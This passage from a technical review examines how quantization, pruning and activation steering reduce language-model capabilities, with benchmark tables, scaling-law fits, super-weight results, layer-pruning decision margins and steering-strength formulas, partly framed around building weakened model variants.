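The curve comes within 5 points of the MMLU scores and 1 point of the GSM8K scores, with slopes of about 3 and 5. This is a weak check, because any steep curve ends up near the floor and GPTQ's errors don't grow exactly like those of uniform rounding. But it shows that one smooth curve per test can account for the scores without a second mechanism, so the case for computation collapse depends on the internal measurements.

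Those measurements do differ between 3 bits and 2. With AWQ, the 3-bit model's gates stayed fairly stable, and its attention (which selects the earlier tokens the model uses) closely matched the original's. In the 2-bit model, nearly 80% of the gates in the middle layers flipped, well above the 50% that random signs would produce, so the error was systematic. Recall of the facts lost by the 4-bit GPTQ model fell from 28% at 4 bits to 18% at 3 and zero at 2.

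However, a model can lose most of a capability before it crosses the boundary between the two modes. At 3 bits, Llama had lost 82% of its GSM8K score, although its internal measurements still fell under signal degradation. A developer therefore can't conclude from intact internal structure that a model can still do mathematics.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues rounded Llama to 2 bits one layer at a time, starting from the first, and left the remaining layers at 16 bits. On facts that had survived 4-bit quantization, accuracy was 65% with one layer rounded, 42% with two, 25% with three, 11% with four and 2.5% with six. The damage is severe, since rounding six of Llama's 32 layers removed nearly all accuracy on these facts. But it looks more gradual than their description of it as instantaneous and irreversible, because each added layer removed only part of the remaining accuracy.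 The number of layers rounded to 2 bits therefore works as a graded measure of the intervention's strength.

One piece of evidence from inside the model is also weaker than it seems. Zhou and colleagues found that the error in the 2-bit model's activations lay mostly along the same directions as the original activations, and took this to mean that the error directly interferes with the model's main features. But they calculated the error by subtracting the original activations from the quantized ones. If the quantized activations no longer resemble the originals at all, the error will contain the original directions whatever caused the damage.

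A useful check would be to repeat the patching and gate tests with Gaussian noise of the same size as the 2-bit rounding error added to the weights. If gates flipped and patches failed as much as they do at 2 bits, the size of the error would be enough to explain the collapse. Otherwise, the way rounding distributes its errors would also matter.

### Which abilities and models fail first

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader comparison by the same research group, covers more than 800 evaluations of 76 quantized configurations on 11 benchmarks. It reports retention, the share of the original model's margin over guessing that the quantized model keeps. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a model that falls from 65% to 45% has kept half of its margin.

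The capability lost in going from 4 bits to 3 depended heavily on the quantization method. Median retention fell by 43.7 points with plain rounding, 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ and 5.9 with SpQR. These drops are not entirely comparable, though 3-bit quantization clearly varies widely in strength. AWQ's drop is small partly because AWQ had sometimes lost more already at 4 bits. For Qwen2.5-7B, retention fell from 86.7% to 83.9% with AWQ and from 96.5% to 82.3% with GPTQ. SpQR stores some weights at higher precision, so it uses more than 3 bits on average.

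Model size matters as much. This table shows the retention of Alibaba's Qwen3 models after quantization with GPTQ.

| Retention | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, all tasks | 71% | 81% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 bits, all tasks | 31% | 44% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 3 bits, common sense | 55% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 94% |
| 3 bits, knowledge | 16% | 39% | 66% | 77% | 84% |
| 3 bits, reasoning | 21% | 24% | 66% | 77% | 86% |
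| 2 bits, all tasks | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Larger models tolerate coarser rounding, but at 2 bits models of every size fail. In earlier results cited by Zhou and colleagues, GPTQ at 3 bits lowered the average score on five tests from 73.7 to 59.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 79.0 to 77.0 for the 70-billion-weight version.

The collapse at 3 bits is least severe on common-sense tests at every model size, and the gap between these and the other tests is widest in the smallest models. As with noise, answer length may explain part of this gap, because the common-sense tests are all multiple-choice, whereas the knowledge and reasoning groups each include one test in which the model must write its own answer.

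The same rounded weights disturb some inputs more than others, so answer length is only part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio in each layer, which compares the layer's original output with the error that rounding adds to it. The ratio was lower for mathematics problems than for ordinary text or common-sense questions. The weight errors were the same in all three cases, but the activations for mathematics lined up more closely with them, which made the output error larger relative to the original output.

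What happens to an error after it enters the network also matters. Zhou and colleagues describe the build-up with the recurrence

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l$$

where *R<sub>l</sub>* is the accumulated error entering layer *l*, relative to the signal, *Q<sub>l</sub>* is the new error from rounding that layer, and *G<sub>l</sub>* is the factor by which the layer amplifies or reduces the error it receives. Suppose 30 layers each add one unit of error. If *G* is 1, the total is 30 units. It is about 10 if *G* is 0.9, and about 165 if *G* is 1.1. A small difference in how layers treat incoming error can therefore decide whether a model survives.

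In the 3-bit Qwen3 models, the middle layers of the small versions kept amplifying the error, while those of the large versions mostly passed it on unchanged or slightly reduced. The large versions also tended to add less error at each layer. The recurrence closely reproduced the total error, but Zhou and colleagues calculated it with *G* and *Q* values measured in those same models. A developer would have to quantize a new model and measure these values before using the recurrence to forecast the damage.

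### Scaling laws for quantized models

Scaling laws are formulas fitted to many models that relate performance to quantities such as size and, for the past several years, precision. In 2023, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that accuracy generally improves with the total number of bits in a model (the number of weights times the bits per weight). In 2024, Kumar and colleagues studied models trained at low precision. Later accounts differ on the best precision found in that study. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 8 bits, and Maskey and colleagues give about 6.

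Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, fitted separate laws for three kinds of task: recalling memorised facts, applying knowledge, and reasoning in several steps. Their formula is

$$-\ln(\text{Acc}_{\text{adj}}) = A\,N^{\alpha}(\log_2 B)^{\beta}(\log_2 C)^{\gamma}\,G^{\delta}$$

Acc<sub>adj</sub> is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. *N* is the number of weights, *B* the number of bits, *C* the number of sample texts GPTQ uses and *G* the group size (not the amplification factor above). Each exponent measures how sensitive performance is to that quantity. The exponent for bits was −0.96 for memorised facts, −0.98 for application and −1.36 for reasoning, so reasoning degrades most when precision drops.

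The combined law for all tasks fitted the 3-, 4- and 8-bit results well, with an adjusted R² of 0.95. It also worked fairly well for the 32-billion-weight Qwen3, which is larger than any model used in the fit. Its predictions there were off by 6 points on average, and by 9 points for memorised facts.

The law does not extend to 2 bits, so Zhou and colleagues left those results out of the main fit. For a model with an adjusted accuracy of 60% at 4 bits, the law gives 52% at 3 bits and 34% at 2, but with the usual settings, 2-bit models score close to guessing. A developer who had measured only 8, 4 and 3 bits could have had an excellent fit and still failed to predict the sharp drop at 2 bits.

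Zhou and colleagues then analysed 2-bit quantization separately. Models with fewer than 2 billion weights collapsed on every kind of task, whatever the settings. For models with at least 4 billion weights, the law again fitted memorised facts (adjusted R² of 0.91) and application (0.87), but not reasoning (0.22). The reasoning scores were flat, which matters more than the poor fit. If every setting leaves the model near the floor, there is little variation to explain, and R² can be low even when the predictions are close.

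Where the law did hold at 2 bits, the settings mattered far more. For memorised facts, the group-size exponent rose from 0.06 to about 0.60. Increasing the group size from 32 to 1,024 therefore multiplies the left-hand side of the formula by about 1.25 at ordinary precisions and by 8 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, this would reduce a model's adjusted accuracy from 50% to less than 1%, while the average bits per weight would fall only from about 2.5 to 2.0. A developer can therefore reach intermediate accuracies within the cliff by adjusting the group size.

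*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared six quantization methods on Llama models with 1 to 70 billion weights. For a given total number of bits, accuracy improved as precision fell from 16 bits per weight to 4, since the same memory could hold a larger model. Below 4 bits the trend reversed. Quantization shifted the models' token probabilities only slightly at 4 bits, for every size tested, but by a large amount at 2 bits. At 3 bits the shift shrank as models grew from 1 to 8 billion weights, consistent with the Qwen3 results.

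Moderate quantization can make a model's uncertainty estimates more reliable, although it does not improve accuracy. Ayadi and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the spread of a model's token probabilities, then tested how well it separated right answers from wrong ones when the questions contained typing errors, slang and similar disturbances. Reliability peaked in medium-sized models at 4 bits. That peak mixes the effects of model size and quantization, but several 4-bit versions of Llama-3-8B also gave better uncertainty estimates than the 16-bit original.

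### Moving the cliff

Ayadi and colleagues found relatively good 2-bit results on two question-answering tests with AQLM-PV, a method that fine-tunes the model as part of quantizing it. This suggests that 2 bits per weight can be enough to hold a capable network. It also fits the earlier finding that compensation without training does not rescue a 2-bit model.

Networks can be quantized to fewer bits if they are trained at low precision from the start. Panferov and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 30 to 800 million weights while rounding both weights and activations to between 1 and 4 bits. The model computes with the rounded numbers, but each training update changes a full-precision copy of the weights. Their method ignores updates to values with large rounding errors, because those updates are the most likely to be wrong. Training remained stable even at 1 bit.

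Panferov and colleagues estimated how many 16-bit weights one low-precision weight is worth: 1.02 at 8 bits, 0.70 at 4, 0.43 at 3, 0.16 at 2 and 0.02 at 1. An 800-million-weight model trained at 2 bits should therefore perform about as well as a 16-bit model with 130 million weights. That is a large drop, but the model still works. They estimated each value separately, without assuming any shape for the curve, so the gradual decline is a real finding. However, they measured loss, and a particular ability could still drop more suddenly.

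Maskey and colleagues tested larger models on practical tasks. They trained three models whose weights take up about the same memory: 4 billion weights at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. They rounded only the weights, and chose the rounding values to suit the weights' distribution instead of spacing them evenly. On MMLU, the models scored 33%, 51% and 52%, in that order. On GSM8K they scored 28%, 49% and 45%, and on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, 13%, 15% and 18%.

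A 1-bit model can thus write programs and solve mathematics problems, at a lower precision than the one that reduced Llama-3.1-8B to repeating common words. How much capability the rounding removed is unknown, because there was no 16-bit model with 31 billion weights to compare with. Maskey and colleagues estimate the loss with a formula that counts a weight stored at *P* bits as 1 − e<sup>−*P*/3.32</sup> of a full-precision weight. By this formula, the 1-bit model, which uses 1.25 bits per weight on average, is equivalent to a model with about 10 billion full-precision weights. The estimate is rough because they fitted the formula to models with at most 3.9 billion weights, and because the formula assumes a gradual decline and cannot represent a sudden drop.

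These results suggest that the sharp drop in capability comes mainly from rounding a network that was not trained with rounded weights. Ordinary training tunes each weight to the exact values of the others. Coarse rounding then changes all of them at once, so later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training. When training includes rounding, it adjusts the weights to compensate for each other's errors. Consistent with this explanation, the GPT-2-size model that Chen and colleagues trained with noise in its weights later tolerated far more noise than the same model trained without it.

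A developer who wants a milder variant therefore can't assume that a given bit-width will affect different models equally. At 3 bits, Qwen3 models keep between 31% and 88% of their margin over guessing, depending on their size. Group size, mixed precision and the number of rounded layers allow finer adjustment, but the developer still has to measure a capability curve for each new model. The loss may not be permanent either, because Zhou and colleagues expect retraining to repair a collapsed model. Rounding can also bring back knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. None of these experiments tested how much of the lost ability someone could recover from a 2-bit model without the original weights.

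## Pruning: removing weights and layers

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network. Like quantization, it makes models smaller and cheaper to run, and engineers usually report its strength as the percentage removed. That percentage alone is a poor predictor of the damage, because one model can lose 30% of its weights with no measurable harm while another fails when a single weight is removed.

### What to remove

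Pruning can remove as little as a single weight, by setting it to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a later method, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of the activation it acts on, so a small weight with a large input can survive. SparseGPT also uses sample text to choose weights, then adjusts the remaining ones to keep each layer's output close to the original. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), magnitude pruning consistently raised perplexity the most, while SparseGPT and Wanda kept it near the original for most models. Falcon 7B was an exception, as its perplexity rose from 19.9 to 85.7 with Wanda.

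Developers can also delete whole layers, or delete whole neurons by removing the matching rows and columns from several weight matrices. A network can work without one of its layers because each layer only adds its output to a running vector, so the next layer still gets roughly the kind of input it got in training. After any of these deletions, the developer can use the model as it is or retrain it to repair some of the damage.

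### Pruning error and quantization error

To compare pruning with rounding, Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, use the signal-to-noise ratio of the weights:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathbb{E}[W^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(W-F(W))^2]}$$

Here *W* is an original weight, *F(W)* is its value after pruning or rounding, and the averages are over all the weights. The unit is the decibel (dB), and each additional 10 dB means the squared error is a tenth as large.

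Deleting a weight causes an error as large as the weight itself. Suppose the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and magnitude pruning deletes every weight between −*t* and *t*. The average squared error is then

$$\int_{-t}^{t} w^2\varphi(w)\,dw = s - 2t\,\varphi(t)$$

where *s* is the share of weights deleted and φ is the Gaussian density. Since the squared weights average 1, this is also the share of their total squared size that pruning destroys. Random deletion destroys a share of *s*.

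| Weights deleted | Squared size lost, smallest first | SNR | Squared size lost, at random | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8% | 20.8 dB | 25% | 6.0 dB |
| 50% | 7.1% | 11.5 dB | 50% | 3.0 dB |
| 75% | 28% | 5.6 dB | 75% | 1.2 dB |
| 90% | 56% | 2.5 dB | 90% | 0.5 dB |

Kuzmin and colleagues compare pruning and quantization at equal memory. Deleting 75% of a 16-bit model's weights saves as much memory as storing them all at 4 bits. For Gaussian weights, 4-bit rounding gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.1 dB, while 75% pruning gives 5.6 dB. By the formula above, pruning reaches the error of 4-bit rounding after deleting about 28% of the weights. The comparison understates pruning's disadvantage because it ignores the memory needed to record which weights remain.

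Very large weights make quantization coarser but barely affect magnitude pruning, so when a set of weights has many such outliers, pruning can produce less error than quantization at compression equivalent to 2 or 3 bits. Kuzmin and colleagues found this pattern in the real weights of 46 standard PyTorch models and three language models.

Benchmark scores roughly agree with this scale. Deleting the smaller half of Gaussian weights removes 7.1% of their squared size, close to the 7.6% error from 3-bit rounding in the previous section's example. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) tested both interventions on reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on its outputs. The 70-billion-weight model averaged 81.8% on three reasoning tests before compression. It scored 81.2% at 4 bits and 72.6% at 3 bits with GPTQ, and 64.2% after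 SparseGPT deleted half its weights. The 32-billion-weight model gave nearly the same results. Deleting half the weights was somewhat worse than 3-bit rounding, and both were much worse than 4-bit rounding. The match is only approximate because GPTQ and SparseGPT both adjust weights in ways that the formula ignores.

### Why the percentage removed is a poor dose

Pruning by the same percentage can damage some networks much more than others. Kuzmin and colleagues pruned several image classifiers by 75% and fine-tuned them. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%, while the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a network designed to be compact, fell from 71.7% to 48.0%.

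Size also matters within one model family, though the difference may appear only under heavier pruning. *PIP* (2025) removed layers from Meta's OPT models. Removing 12.5% of the layers raised loss by similar amounts, 0.19 in the 1.3-billion-weight model and 0.17 in the 6.7-billion-weight model. Removing 29% of the smaller model's layers raised its loss by 1.77, but removing 31% of the larger model's layers raised its loss by only 0.98.

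Which parts are removed matters most. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied four Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or programming. They ranked each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's own task than on question answering and everyday dialogue. When they deleted the lowest-ranked 10% of neurons, the 7-billion-weight mathematics model scored 92% on GSM8K, down from 94%. When they deleted the highest-ranked 10% instead, the models lost all accuracy on their own task.

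### Single critical weights

In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported the most extreme case, individual "super weights" whose removal ruins a language model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. The accuracy figures below are for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

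| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |

The result therefore holds for these models, and in Mistral-7B removing a single weight out of about 7 billion is enough to produce it. The measured damage depends heavily on the test. OLMo-7B could no longer predict ordinary text, but it still answered most multiple-choice questions correctly, because that only requires giving the right option a higher probability than the others.

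A super weight is so important because it multiplies the largest activation in the network. A weight's size alone does not show that it is a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues set the two largest weights of the relevant matrices to zero in five other models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B, with no measurable effect. This does not establish their conclusion that the phenomenon is not universal, because the weights they removed may not have been super weights. Yu and colleagues had located super weights by the activation spikes they cause. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports columns with such a weight in every model it examined. Its rule selects columns in which the largest weight is at least 1,000 times the median, and it recovers the published positions in three Llama models without running them.

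The signal-to-noise scale also fails for super weights, because a single weight contributes almost nothing to the total squared size. A usable dose for pruning has to specify the kind of part removed, how the method ranks those parts, and what percentage of them it removes.

### Layer pruning and the depth of the decision

Models often keep their scores until some percentage of their layers is removed, then fail abruptly. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (May 2026), Shi, Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how deep in the network the right answer appears. They studied Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, which have 32 layers each, and Qwen3-4B, which has 36.

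They used multiple-choice questions and read out a provisional answer after every layer, as Zhou and colleagues did for facts in quantized models. For each layer *l*, Shi and colleagues computed a decision margin:

$$M_l = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(a_{q,l} - b_{q,l}\right)$$

Here *Q* is the number of questions, *a<sub>q,l</sub>* is the logit (raw score) of the correct option on question *q*, and *b<sub>q,l</sub>* is the highest logit among the wrong options. A positive margin means the correct option leads on average.

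In the intact models, the margin stayed negative through the early layers, then jumped above zero at layer 18 in Llama-3-8B, layer 19 in Llama-2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this transition the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase. Llama-3-8B's provisional answers still changed during the silent phase. Up to about layer 13, the model nearly always chose the same option, whatever the question. Between layers 13 and 18 its answers spread across the options, and the correct one took the lead only after that.

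Shi and colleagues next removed layers one at a time, each time choosing the layer that changed its input least. After each removal, they recalculated the scores for the remaining layers and tested the model again. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they restarted from a different selection of layers. The first 11 layers removed from Llama-3-8B, 34% of the total, all lay between layers 18 and 28. The twelfth was layer 17, and the model with 12 layers missing had collapsed.

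They argue that the silent phase prepares the decision and the decisive phase mostly strengthens it. If pruning removes only decisive layers, the margin shrinks but still becomes positive before the output. If pruning continues into the silent phase, too few layers remain to complete the preparation, and the transition never happens. The final answers stay biased towards one option, as in the early layers of an intact model.

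Shi and colleagues' comparison of activations supports this. They removed half of Llama-3-8B's layers and checked which layer of the original model most closely matched the pruned model's last layer. It was layer 24 when they averaged over all tokens, but only layer 9 at the token where the model gives its answer. This suggests that much of the deep layers' content survived, but the decision did not get past an early stage.

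Other results fit the two-phase account less well. Shi and colleagues also deleted single layers from Llama-3-8B and averaged its accuracy over seven tests. The model scored 75.9% without layer 19, which is in the decisive phase. It scored 68.7% without layer 17 and 74.8% without layer 16, both in the silent phase. The larger drop therefore seems to come from layer 17 itself rather than from its phase. Qwen3-4B did not collapse when it lost layer 2, deep in its silent phase, along with three decisive layers, so their statement that pruning the silent phase triggers immediate collapse is too strong. The Llama models lost silent layers only after losing most of the decisive ones, so their collapse might have come from the number of layers removed rather than the phase those layers were in.

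They also added noise to the activations and found that it reduced the margin more in the silent phase. But noise in an early layer passes through more layers, which can amplify it, so the test does not show that the early layers themselves are more fragile.

The sharp drop in accuracy may also reflect a more gradual change inside the model. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B, the margin at the final layer shrank steadily as pruning increased, until it fell below zero. Because accuracy depends only on whether the margin is above zero, it can drop sharply even when the margin shrinks gradually. Shi and colleagues deny that collapse results from a gradual loss of information, but their measurements don't rule this out.

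### Could the transition forecast the cliff?

Across combinations of model and test, Shi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the transition layer and the critical pruning ratio, the percentage at which performance collapses. Models with later transition layers tolerate less pruning. This would help with building a milder variant, because finding the transition requires only running the intact model on some questions, without pruning it first.

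The evidence for such a forecast is thin. It comes from three models, and Shi and colleagues do not say how many combinations the correlation is based on. Tests on the same model are also not independent. Two of the models have almost the same transition (layers 18 and 19) and the third has a much later one (layer 30), so the data form roughly two clusters. Two clusters produce a strong correlation almost automatically. The model with the late transition is also the smallest and the only one from the Qwen family, and either difference could explain its lower tolerance.

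The transition does not always exist, either. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a description, Llama-2-7B's margin was negative at every layer even before pruning. A model can also collapse before it loses its whole decisive phase, which is about 40% of the layers in the Llama models and 17% in Qwen3-4B. Llama-3-8B had collapsed at 37.5%, while its last three layers were still in place. The transition could be a reasonable place to start looking for the cliff in a new model. To show that it is more useful than that, someone would have to use it to predict the critical percentage for several unseen models before pruning them.

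### Neuron pruning and outputs that never stop

Capability declines more gradually when neurons are pruned. In April 2026, Siam and colleagues deleted between 5% and 35% of the feed-forward neurons in their four models, starting with the least task-specific. They tested the mathematics models on GSM8K and the programming models on HumanEval. The last column gives the share of the larger mathematics model's outputs that got stuck in repetition or failed to end.

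| Neurons deleted | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B | Failed to stop, maths 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 47.6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% | 2.4% |
| 15% | 89.2% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 38.4% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| 25% | 82.9% | 63.0% | 59.8% | 22.0% | 45.7% |
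| 30% | 68.7% | 47.4% | 51.2% | 19.5% | 99.7% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% | 99.6% |

Siam and colleagues place a threshold at 15–20% pruning, beyond which accuracy falls faster and more outputs fail to stop. This is a fair average, but no model follows it closely. The larger mathematics model declines slowly up to 25% and then loses 14 points in one step. Of the programming models, the smaller loses 15 points at the first step, and the larger declines at a fairly even rate from 10%. Each programming score comes from a single run on 164 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

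At 30% pruning, the larger mathematics model still solved 69% of the problems, but it almost never ended its output properly. It usually wrote a correct solution and then repeated symbols or phrases until it reached the length limit. Siam and colleagues counted these answers as correct. A developer who counted them as failures would conclude that the model had lost the ability, although a user could recover the answers with a rule that cuts off the output after the solution.

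In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, repetition accompanied a loss of ability. With 70% of its weights deleted, the 32-billion-weight reasoning model repeated a short group of sentences until it ran out of space, and it scored 20% on a four-option test. With 80% deleted, it repeated a single sentence and scored 2%. Random guessing would score about 25%, and a score well below that usually means the model no longer gives a usable answer. Repetition is a useful warning sign because it can be detected without an answer key, but it does not show by itself how much ability remains.

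### Facts before reasoning

Jin and colleagues reported in 2023 that shrinking a language model impairs its recall of facts from training before it impairs its use of information in the prompt, which would be a clear case of uneven collapse. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a more recent check. The table shows the 70-billion-weight model's scores after pruning with SparseGPT, without retraining. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, which the model had to supply from memory in this test. In Temporal Sequences, the model uses a timeline in the prompt to work out when a person was free. In FOLIO, it judges a conclusion using premises in the prompt. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

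| Weights deleted | MuSiQue | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 30% | 14% | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 40% | 6% | 57% | 74% | 99% |
| 50% | 6% | 27% | 71% | 97% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 96% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

At 60% pruning, the model answered no MuSiQue question exactly right but still solved 96% of the timeline problems, which fits the earlier finding. Differences in difficulty could also explain this result. AIME depends far less on stored facts than MuSiQue does, yet its score also fell to zero by 60%, and Zhang and colleagues observe that harder tests collapse earlier. The best evidence that memory is especially vulnerable comes from 40% pruning, where the MuSiQue score more than halved while the AIME score fell by only a tenth. But the MuSiQue drop was just eight questions out of 100,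 in a single run. Results from the 32-billion-weight model can't confirm the pattern, because that model scored about 1% on MuSiQue before any pruning.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of knowledge to having fewer weights, and recommend quantization for tasks that need knowledge. Their 3-bit results do not support this well. In averages over three runs, 3-bit GPTQ cut the larger model's MuSiQue score from 13.3% to 4.7%, while deleting half the weights cut it to 6.7%. The model thus lost knowledge early under strong rounding too, although quantization removed no weights.

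Even if a developer removed hazardous knowledge this way, a user could supply the missing facts in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave an unpruned 7-billion-weight reasoning model ten retrieved passages with each MuSiQue question, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 3.6 to 13.5. The 32-billion-weight model scored 11.0 without passages.

### What retraining restores

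Siam and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on about 7,000 examples of the relevant task, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. At 35% pruning, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 43% to 68% in the larger programming model, from 7% to 31% in the smaller programming model, from 58% to 74% in the larger mathematics model, and from 22% to 51% in the smaller mathematics model. Across the four models, it recovered between 43% and 59% of the lost accuracy. It also removed most of the repetition. The share of outputs that failed to stop fell from nearly 100% to 18% in the larger mathematics model, and to 1.5% or less in the programming models.

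How well a model recovers from layer pruning depends on how many layers are removed. After fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues' Llama-3-8B averaged 84.6% on seven tests with 31% of its layers removed, about the same as with 12.5% removed (83.8%). Three other methods of choosing which layers to remove averaged only 50% to 63% with 31% removed, though failed training runs may explain part of the gap. One of these methods scored 31% on MMLU with 12.5% of layers removed but 60% with 31% removed, a difference that is hard to attribute to the pruning. When Shi and colleagues removed 37.5% of the layers, fine-tuning only partly restored the transition to the correct answer. With 41% or 44% removed, it no longer brought the margin above zero. They conclude that training cannot replace the missing depth, but they trained for only three passes over their data, and a longer run might have recovered more.

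*Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed between 10% and 90% of the layers of several models and retrained them to represent the meaning of texts. The final training loss rose little with up to 30–40% of the layers removed. It depended more on how many weights remained than on the percentage removed, and predicted performance fell sharply as a model shrank toward one billion weights. For models that will be retrained, the remaining size may therefore be a better measure of how strong the pruning is than the percentage removed.

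A developer who releases a pruned model as a milder variant has to measure its abilities both before and after fine-tuning. None of these studies tried to restore a hazardous ability, but many people who could download the weights could also obtain 7,000 training examples.

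## Steering strength

Steering targets a particular behaviour, unlike noise, rounding and pruning. It pushes a model's activations in a direction associated with, for example, honesty or joy, and any loss of skill is a side effect. The steering coefficient α therefore has two dose-response curves, one for the intended behaviour and one for the damage. Steering's practical value depends on how much skill the model loses at the α needed to change its behaviour.

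### Building and adding the vector

To build a steering vector, an experimenter needs one set of texts that express a concept and another set that do not. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, had Google's Gemma 3 12B write 500 passages expressing a concept such as joy. The comparison set was either 500 passages expressing the opposite, or 500 that the model under study wrote from an empty prompt. They ran all the passages through that model, recorded its activations at one layer, and averaged them over each set to get μ₊ (with the concept) and μ₋ (without it). The steering vector *v* is the difference, and steering adds α times this vector to the activations *a* at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt:

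$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad a' = a + \alpha v$$

A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. As with activation noise, anyone who runs the model themselves can switch the steering off.

### How α changes token probabilities

In a real network, the steered activations pass through many more layers before the model chooses a token, so the effect of α is hard to calculate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore analysed a simplified model in which a single matrix turns activations into logits. In this model, each concept is a set of tokens, no token belongs to two concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other. The model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts rarely correspond to neat sets of words.

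Because the matrix is linear, adding α*v* to the activations adds α*M(z)* to the logit of each token *z*, apart from a constant that is the same for every token. Here

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{c\in P}\ln p(z\mid c)\;-\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_{c\in N}\ln p(z\mid c)$$

where *P* contains the *q* contexts with the concept and *N* the *q* contexts without it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call *M(z)* the token's log-odds. It is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept. Adding α*M* to a logit multiplies the token's probability by e<sup>α*M*</sup>, and the model then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

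$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Suppose a model has only two tokens to choose from, and *M* is 1 higher for the target token than for the other. If the target's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), start at −4, its probability is 1.8%. Steering adds α to the log-odds, so the probability is 12% at α = 2, 50% at α = 4 and 88% at α = 6. This S-shaped curve is as steep at its midpoint as a four-parameter logistic with a slope parameter of 4. If the log-odds start at −2 on another prompt, the midpoint is α = 2. The midpoint can therefore differ between prompts even when the vector and model are the same.

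With more than two tokens, some probabilities rise and then fall as α increases. A token gains probability as long as its *M* is above the average *M* of the model's current output, but that average also rises with α and can overtake the token's *M*. The table shows an invented example in which "happy" has *M* = 1, "ecstatic" has *M* = 2 and all other words have *M* = 0.

| α | Other words | "Happy" | "Ecstatic" | Both joyful words | Rise in loss |
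|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% | 3.13 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 6.76 |

The probability of "happy" peaks a little above α = 2, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability peaks like this, except that tokens with the highest *M* keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. The total probability of the target concept rises throughout. They write this total as an S-shaped function (a hyperbolic tangent) of a transformed α. The transformation can stretch the curve unevenly, so the S need not be symmetrical.

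### Loss at small and very large α

The last column of the table gives the rise in loss if the correct words still occur with their original probabilities. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\alpha^{2}}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

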